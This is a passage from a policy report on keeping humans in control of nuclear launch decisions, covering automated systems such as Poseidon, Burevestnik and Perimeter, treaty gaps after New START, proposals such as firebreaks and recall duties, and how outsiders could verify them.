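Most of the statements also do not specify when a human must make the launch decision. A leader who switched on a fully automatic retaliation system could claim to have made the decision in advance and left the machine to carry it out. The wording agreed in Lima arguably does not rule this out. The American law would, if officials followed it, because it calls for human action in executing the decision as well.

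*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* treats nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles as a subject for new agreements with other nuclear powers. This is the right approach, since none of the existing statements mentions uncrewed platforms or recall. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, urges governments to go beyond "human in the loop" and specify the degree of control they require. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that autonomous conventional weapons could set off an escalation that ends in nuclear use, even if a president makes the final decision in full accordance with every pledge.

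### What governments do

American forces largely match the American promise on delivery. The B-21 bomber will have a crew on nuclear missions, and missile crews still have to turn keys. It is doubtful whether they match the part about "informing" the president. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to interpret large streams of data. This does not break the promise as long as a person handles the result. But the false report about a Chinese ship during the Iran war also passed through several people, so having people involved at this stage may not achieve much.

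Russia's behaviour at the UN shows that its position on human control has little to do with its new weapons. The Russian delegate called the draft resolution premature two days after the Poseidon test of October 2025. On 3 November the American delegate complained that Russia had tested its nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile "during this very first committee". The delegate called the weapons "destabilizing" but could not accuse Russia of breaking a promise, because Russia had made none that covered them.

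Two exercises suggest that people normally give the order to fire, including in North Korea, which threatens an automatic strike in its law. On 22 October 2025 Putin supervised a nuclear exercise by video link, in which Russian forces fired an ICBM, a submarine missile and cruise missiles from bombers. In April 2024 North Korean state media reported that Kim oversaw a rehearsal of a command system called "nuclear trigger", in which units received an alert and moved through set procedures before firing. Both governments chose what to show, and neither exercise shows what would happen if the leader were dead.

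Budgets are even less informative about automation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the United States would spend about $79 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning. That total includes satellites, aircraft and radios, and most of it would be needed even without AI. Spending on weapons is easier to interpret. Russia has built two submarines for Poseidon and started a third. These are better evidence of its intentions than a statement in a report to a conference.

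Britain and France have given up almost nothing to keep their promises. Both rely on crewed submarines, France also has crewed aircraft, and neither is known to want an uncrewed nuclear weapon.

### What an unverifiable promise is worth

Sceptics can point out that most leaders are promising what they would do anyway, since few want to give up control over nuclear war. Russia and North Korea, whose weapons and laws cause the most concern, have promised the least. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle of human control "necessary" but "insufficient" because there are no agreed rules and no way to hold anyone to account (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

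A promise is less reassuring if a state with something to hide would be likely to make it too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a government secretly plans to automate its nuclear launches. If 90% of governments without such plans would make the promise, and 80% of those with such plans would too, the promise should lower the outsider's estimate only to 9%. If fear of exposure meant that only 30% of governments with secret plans would make the promise, the estimate would fall below 4%. These figures are invented, but they show how leaks, procurement records and foreign intelligence can make a promise more credible even without formal verification, by making a lie more likely to be exposed.

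Promises can also affect a government's own forces. A rule that requires a positive human action gives engineers a definite feature to build, such as a launch circuit that stays open until someone closes it. It also gives an officer or a member of Congress a reason to object to a design that doesn't require that action. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that international limits on AI would be difficult to verify and recommends that states manage the risks partly through self-imposed limits. These limits don't require foreign inspectors, because the government's own officials can examine the system.

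It is hard to show that this has happened yet. The US Air Force was reluctant to fly nuclear bombers without a crew in 2016, six years before the posture review, so the policy may have recorded an existing military preference. The better evidence for an effect is that the principle has spread and lasted. Three states endorsed it jointly in 2022, China joined in 2024, and India followed in 2026, as did Russia in vaguer terms. The Trump administration opposed UN rules on military AI and had no attachment to Biden's policies, yet it repeated this one.

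Supporters also hope that a modest promise will lead to larger ones. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American network that favours a restrained foreign policy, calls human control a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control with China. Australia's delegate said in the UN debate that the resolution sent a "demand signal" to the nuclear powers. The resolution has not yet led to active talks between the major nuclear powers.

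A public promise of human control is most useful against the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A state that wants to frighten its enemies with a computer-controlled launch has to announce it, and if the state has promised human control, everyone can see the breach without an inspector. Other governments could agree in advance how they would respond. But a state can also automate in secret. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter for years, and a promise of human control would have given the Americans no better chance of finding it.

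## Arms control proposals and how they could be verified

No treaty in force limits how many Poseidon torpedoes or Burevestnik missiles Russia may build, and no treaty has ever required a person to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Until February 2026, New START capped most American and Russian strategic weapons, but neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik counted toward its limits.

### What New START counted

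New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, a combined 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each country could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year and had to notify the other when it moved the weapons, as Melamed and Rusten (2019) explain in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, a paper for NTI.

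The treaty applied only to weapons that met its definitions. It defined a heavy bomber, for example, as a bomber with a range above 8,000 kilometres or equipment for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Neither criterion required a crew, so an uncrewed bomber would probably have counted. The treaty had no category for Poseidon, a torpedo, or Burevestnik, a ground-launched cruise missile.

If either country believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, the treaty did allow it to raise the matter in the oversight body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. But the two governments would have had to agree on whether and how the limits applied, so either could block a decision.

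In May 2019 two senior American officials told a Senate committee that New START might no longer be sufficient, partly because Russia was developing strategic weapons that would not count under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, said the new weapons were "not a subject matter of the treaty", but TASS reported that he was willing to discuss them in separate talks on strategic stability.

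Some opponents of extending the treaty argued that this gap was a reason to let it lapse. Melamed and Rusten disagreed because the treaty would cover Russia's new ICBM, Sarmat, and any Avangard gliding warheads mounted on ICBMs, and because Poseidon was unlikely to enter service before 2027, when even an extended treaty would have expired. The two countries extended New START in 2021, and neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik was in service when it expired. But the commission never settled whether they should count under the treaty. Russia called off a meeting planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

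Before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Devyatkin (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, wrote in February that Russia had not withdrawn the offer but insisted that any restraint be mutual. In June NIPP (2026), a think tank that is very critical of Russia's record on treaties, wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing the old limits. The United States has not promised to continue, and neither side can send inspectors to the other. Putin's offer would have preserved only the old limits, so Russia could still have built Poseidons if Trump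 had accepted it.

### A launcher on the ocean floor

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 might limit where Russia can place Poseidon on the ocean floor. Its members, which include Russia and the United States but not France, may not place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The ban also covers "launching installations" and other structures built specifically to store, test or use such weapons.

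A launcher containing a Poseidon torpedo and fixed to the Atlantic floor would break the Seabed Treaty, but the same launcher would be legal within 12 nautical miles of Russia's coast. If the torpedo's reported range of 10,000 kilometres is right, it could still reach New York from there. The voyage would take more than two days, however, and Russia would lose the surprise that makes a seabed weapon dangerous. Placing a launcher in American territorial waters without permission would break the law of the sea.

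A Poseidon that settled on the seabed by itself and waited there would be a harder case. When the United States ratified the treaty, it took the view that a vehicle able to navigate in the water counts as a ship, and that a ship may anchor to or rest on the seabed. Russia could claim that a waiting Poseidon is no different from a resting submarine. The obvious reply is that Poseidon is itself a nuclear weapon, which members may not place on the seabed at all. No court or conference has decided the question.

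The treaty is also hard to enforce. Members may observe each other's seabed activities and ask for consultations or a joint inspection, but they would first have to find an object about 20 metres long on the ocean floor. A member that still had doubts could go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The START treaty of 1991 went further by banning seabed launchers even in a country's own waters. But the ban covered only launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles, and the treaty expired in 2009. A new treaty could reuse that language and add torpedoes.

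### Keeping crews on launch platforms

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms. Bombers and submarines carrying nuclear weapons would need people on board. The main advantage is that no state would have to scrap anything, since none is known to operate an uncrewed nuclear-armed bomber or submarine.

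The proposed ban would not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik as long as they function as delivery vehicles. If Burevestnik really could loiter for months awaiting orders, diplomats would have to argue about whether it still counted as one. The text would also need an exception for missile silos, because their crews work in separate control centres. The ban would most disadvantage insecure states that might want uncrewed patrols to protect a small force.

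NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that the risks of "fully autonomous" nuclear weapons justify a ban. It points to software that struggles to identify objects, plan a route without satellite navigation and resist cyberattacks. This argument weakens as the software improves, and it depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Russia could say that a torpedo following a preset route to a port that people selected is no more autonomous than an ICBM.

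### Counting or banning nuclear-powered drones

Melamed and Rusten argue that future treaties should cover new kinds of strategic weapons. They also ask whether some of these weapons are dangerous enough to ban outright, partly because an accident could spread radioactive material. The 2019 explosion during the recovery of a Burevestnik supports this concern.

Counting Poseidon torpedoes under a treaty would be simpler to negotiate. In a proposal for a successor to New START, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Acton and Vaddi show how this might work for a different weapon, a nuclear-armed gliding missile launched from ships or submarines. Russia and the United States would agree in advance that the missile was a new kind of strategic weapon and counted under the treaty. To make verification easier, they would also keep it off certain vessels that carry non-nuclear missiles. Russia could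 similarly agree to carry Poseidon only on the submarines built for it, and each torpedo space would count as one launcher and one warhead.

Twelve or even 18 Poseidons would fit easily under the old limits, so counting them toward those limits would not stop the programme. Russia would give up a few other weapons, or none if it were far enough below the limits. A ban would remove the torpedo and the danger of it travelling unattended, but Russia would want something in return.

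"Nuclear-powered" is also a poor way to define what a ban should cover. It would exclude North Korea's Haeil, which apparently has no reactor, but include the conventionally armed torpedo with a disposable reactor that Chinese researchers proposed. A better definition might be any nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle with a range of more than 600 kilometres, the distance that New START used to identify long-range air-launched cruise missiles. That would cover Poseidon and the longer-range Haeil-2, but verifying it would require establishing that the warhead was nuclear.

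### A joint pledge and rules for launch

In his July 2026 speech on AI and nuclear war, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called on nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, either in a treaty or through coordinated national policies. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are the natural group to start with. Britain, China, France and the United States have already endorsed the principle in some form, so the main gain would be a clear commitment from Russia.

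A pledge by the five would still leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Another objection, made in War on the Rocks, is that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little about the more realistic danger of an unintended launch by people misled by an AI system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of its magazine, therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards. The association is also preparing a list of specific options with two research groups as part of *Firebreaks*, a joint project of the European Leadership Network.

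A firebreak is a barrier that an automated process cannot cross unless a person acts. In Kimball's two examples, states would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons, and would not use AI to choose targets, either in advance war plans or during a nuclear war. These rules are much more definite than "human in the loop" because an engineer could tell whether a design complied. They also conflict with the Pentagon's plan, as Kimball describes it, to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. The more those systems share, the harder it is to say where a nuclear firebreak should go.

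Rules written only for AI would also miss Perimeter, which could work without any machine learning. A rule against automated launch should therefore apply to every kind of automation. It should also require a person to act after the warning or explosion, not only when a leader switches the system on. Russia could probably accept such a rule and keep Perimeter if duty officers still have to fire the command rockets. North Korea would have to change its law, or at least explain that "automatically" in the law refers to action by people.

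NTI calls automated retaliation "highly risky" and says states should avoid it. Lowther and McGiffin would object that a rule against it could leave a country unable to respond to a fast attack. But a country worried about this could build sturdier communications without breaking the rule.

### A duty to provide recall

No government is known to have proposed a treaty that would require slow nuclear weapons to have a recall function, although Frankel worked out several technical ideas for missiles in 1990. A rule could require any nuclear weapon that travels for more than four hours to remain able to accept a stop order until shortly before it arrives. That limit would exempt ballistic missiles and today's air-launched cruise missiles, which fly for up to about three hours. Russia would notice that the United States would have to change nothing.

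Russia would also have better reasons to refuse, because listening for a recall would make Poseidon easier to find and an enemy might steal the recall code. A duty to disarm after losing contact would be even harder for Russia to accept. It built the torpedo because it feared losing its power to retaliate, so it would probably rather trade the weapon away than keep it under these terms.

Russia could more easily promise not to launch autonomous nuclear torpedoes on warning, since a slow torpedo gains almost nothing from leaving a few minutes earlier. Waiting for a confirmed nuclear explosion would remove most of the danger of a mistaken launch, and would not require a radio link to the torpedo. It would not provide a way to stop torpedoes already launched if a ceasefire were agreed, and Russia might still want to launch early if it thought the United States was about to sink the submarine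 carrying them.

### Reports and fail-safe exchanges

Under the least demanding proposals, governments would only discuss how they prevent accidents. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to regularly tell a standing group of government experts where they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done about the risks. An editorial in Arms Control Today adds independent audits. NTI's call for fail-safe reviews is similarly undemanding, because states could compare how they organise a review without revealing the weaknesses it found.

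Officers from rival states could explain to each other how they test warning software against false alarms, or how they keep a routine update from reaching a launch system. Such information helps the other side avoid a mistake and does little to help it attack. Audits would reveal more, because an auditor who could judge a launch system would have to learn its weak points. A government would therefore accept only its own auditors, and other countries would have to trust them.

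Russia and the United States could also extend their test-launch notifications to Poseidon and Burevestnik. Under a 1988 agreement, they notify each other before test launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The agreement does not cover torpedoes or cruise missiles. Adding the two weapons would make Russia's tests less secret, but it would reduce the chance that a nuclear-powered missile circling for 15 hours would be mistaken for an attack.

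### What outsiders could check

Verification works best on large objects that take a long time to build. The times in the last column are rough.

| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders can observe | Time needed to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines for Poseidon | Hulls in the shipyard and in port | Years |
| Burevestnik launch sites | Pads, garages and roads | Months to years |
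| Tests of either weapon | Tracking aircraft, ships, closed areas, sometimes radiation | Days, but a new weapon needs many tests |
| Torpedoes in storage | Very little without inspectors | Unknown |
| Crews on nuclear bombers | Training, exercises and cockpits, with inspectors | Hours to weeks, if the aircraft can fly both ways |
| Recall functions | A demonstration | Minutes, if the change is in software |
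| Human control of launch | Drills and equipment that the owner chooses to show | Minutes, if the change is in software |

How long a breach takes matters as much as how visible it is. If foreign intelligence had a 20% chance each year of discovering any secret breach, a submarine that takes ten years to build would have an 89% chance of being discovered before it was finished (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A software change that takes a week would have about a 0.4% chance, and the new code might run for years before anyone found it.

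Outsiders have already used satellite images and aircraft movements to follow the Burevestnik programme. The submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk are too big to hide. Counting the torpedoes they carry would require inspectors, but a treaty could avoid this by counting every submarine as fully loaded. New START used a similar rule, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead whatever it carried.

Warheads are harder to verify. New START inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object Russia declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear, but a torpedo with a reactor contains nuclear fuel even if its warhead is conventional, and the reactor would be radioactive after a test run. Inspectors might need to examine the front section separately, which Russia would be unlikely to welcome.

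Other countries could only partly verify a requirement that nuclear bombers carry a crew. A B-21 may look the same in satellite images with or without people inside. Inspectors could watch the crew board for an exercise and confirm that the cockpit had working controls, but a later government could still send the aircraft out without a crew. A rule that every nuclear bomber be wired so that its weapons cannot be armed without a pilot would be stronger, because rewiring the aircraft would take longer than changing an order.

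Human control of launch is the hardest to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have "no means of verification" of it. In Perimeter's 1984 test, for example, foreign sensors could in principle have detected the command rocket and the ICBM, but the ICBM's exhaust would not have shown whether a person or a machine had ordered it to fire.

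### Demonstrations, disclosures and observed exercises

Partial checks could still make cheating harder. A demonstration could show that a launch circuit stays open until two officers turn their keys. It could not prove that no other circuit exists, but a cheating government would have to build and hide a second circuit in every missile field and keep the engineers quiet. Physical firebreaks are also easier to demonstrate than software ones, because an inspector can more easily confirm that no cable runs between two rooms than that a program will never send a message.

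To show that its software had not changed, a government could use a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a whole program. Changing even one character of the program almost certainly changes the number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the code. The government could hand over the number today and let inspectors recalculate it next year and compare the two, without showing them the program.

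Inspectors would still not know whether the original program required human approval, whether the launch system was running that file, or whether the computer doing the calculation had been rigged. Programs also need updates to fix faults and keep out hackers, and each update would change the number. The method is therefore best suited to a small component that should never change, such as the code that checks whether both keys have turned. A government would first have to let foreigners study that component, which is much less sensitive than the whole command system.

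Countries could verify recall functions by exchanging telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts of its own performance during a test. The U.S. Department of Defense lists an annex on such exchanges among the parts of New START. If Russia launched a Burevestnik without a warhead, ordered it to turn back and shared the telemetry, American experts could confirm that it had done so on command. They might also learn something about its radio receiver, and the missiles in service could have different software from the one tested. But the test would prove that Russia had built a working recall function, and nobody outside Russia now knows whether it has.

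Foreign observers could also attend a launch exercise. They would mostly see routine procedures and learn little about what happens when leaders are dead and communications have failed, which is when a state is most likely to rely on automation. To be useful, the exercise would have to include a false alarm or a lost connection, but few militaries would let rivals watch how they respond.

None of these checks would establish compliance on its own. But if a country had to hide a programme from several independent checks, more people would have to know about it, and more of them might reveal it. Together, the checks are probably enough for a political pledge, but a treaty on which a country would stake its ability to retaliate would need stronger verification.

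### What would make an insecure state agree

Russia has tied its new weapons to American missile defence since 2018, so missile defence is the obvious subject for a trade. When the two countries signed New START, each issued a statement on missile defence, but neither statement was legally binding. A new agreement could set a binding limit on interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each side 100. The United States now has 44, so it could accept the old limit and still more than double the number it has to defend against North Korea.

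In the earlier example, an American first strike left Russia with 310 of 1,550 warheads. If all 100 interceptors hit different warheads, 210 would still get through, so Russia would have little need for Poseidon as insurance. In return for the limit on interceptors, Russia could stop at the submarines it has and keep its torpedoes ashore under inspection, or give up both nuclear-powered weapons.

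Trump would have to give up the most ambitious version of Golden Dome, which could include thousands of interceptors in orbit, in exchange for Russia giving up weapons that add about one percent to its deployed warheads. To Washington this looks like a bad deal. Russia may also value the weapons too highly to give them up for little in return, since Starchak writes that the Kremlin is confident they give it leverage over the United States. Russian leaders could point out that the United States withdrew from the last missile defence treaty on six months' notice, and ask why the next would last longer.

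A smaller trade looks more realistic. The United States could limit only interceptors in space, which do not exist yet, and Russia could limit only Poseidon and Burevestnik, which are not yet in service. Both sides would give up plans instead of working weapons. Each could also see the other preparing to cheat, because the United States would have to launch its interceptors into orbit and the submarines that carry Poseidon have to leave port.

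Missile defence matters less to a state that mainly fears decapitation. Its enemies could instead promise not to attack its nuclear command system, including by hacking it. In the earlier example of a state with 100 warheads, the launch order had a 30% chance of not getting through. Cutting that to 10% would require no new weapons. The promise would be impossible to verify and might be broken on the first day of a war, but the state could achieve the same reduction alone by spending on back-up command posts.

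The United States and South Korea could stop rehearsing strikes on North Korea's leadership if North Korea replaced its "automatic and immediate" response with a rule that somebody must first confirm the attack. Because outsiders could see whether the exercises had stopped but could not check the rule, this would be a poor bargain for the United States and South Korea unless they believe that North Korea's present rule might start a war by accident.

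### Diplomacy in 2026

None of these trades is under negotiation. The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association, the five recognised nuclear powers insisted on removing every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to treat discussions as urgent. The last draft instead asked them for "constructive dialogue".

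The five nuclear-weapon states have held their own informal talks, the "P5 process", since 2010. France, which chairs the talks, had proposed an agenda for 2026 that included reducing strategic risks, a halt to making material for bombs, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a future "security framework". Officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, but by November none of the governments had said what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In the week of the meeting, an American official publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and repeated accusations against Russia. Several diplomats called the presentation confrontational.

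For about a week in November, an agreement on AI looked possible. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that, ahead of a summit in Shenzhen, Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Negotiators had reportedly chosen AI because Ukraine and North Korea were too difficult. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China did not want it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP Learns of Talks Between China, Russia and the US on AI* (2026).

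Xi, Putin and Trump met on 19 November. In their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not set a date or mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, which is even vaguer than what Xi and Biden had affirmed two years earlier. Kommersant reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, whether with the United States alone or with China too.

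China has long refused to join arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. One hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. If that is accurate, China is at least suggesting terms for a deal.

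To restart talks, Kimball suggests that all five states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. The Arms Control Association puts these at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could check most of them. Kimball does not say in his July speech or his December editorial whether a torpedo tube on Khabarovsk would count as a launcher. Including it would be easy, and the best time would be before the first Poseidon goes on patrol.

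The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to fill the gap. Governments hold them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which does not usually deal with nuclear weapons. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported, governments agreed to start developing rules over the next two years but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The talks have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Even if the rules covered nuclear weapons, they might not apply to Poseidon if it were sailing to a port whose coordinates people had entered. The Arms Control Association complained in 2024 that none of the main efforts on military AI and autonomous weapons dealt adequately with the risk of nuclear escalation. New rules could still reduce that risk indirectly, for example by restricting conventional drones that hunt for missile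 submarines.
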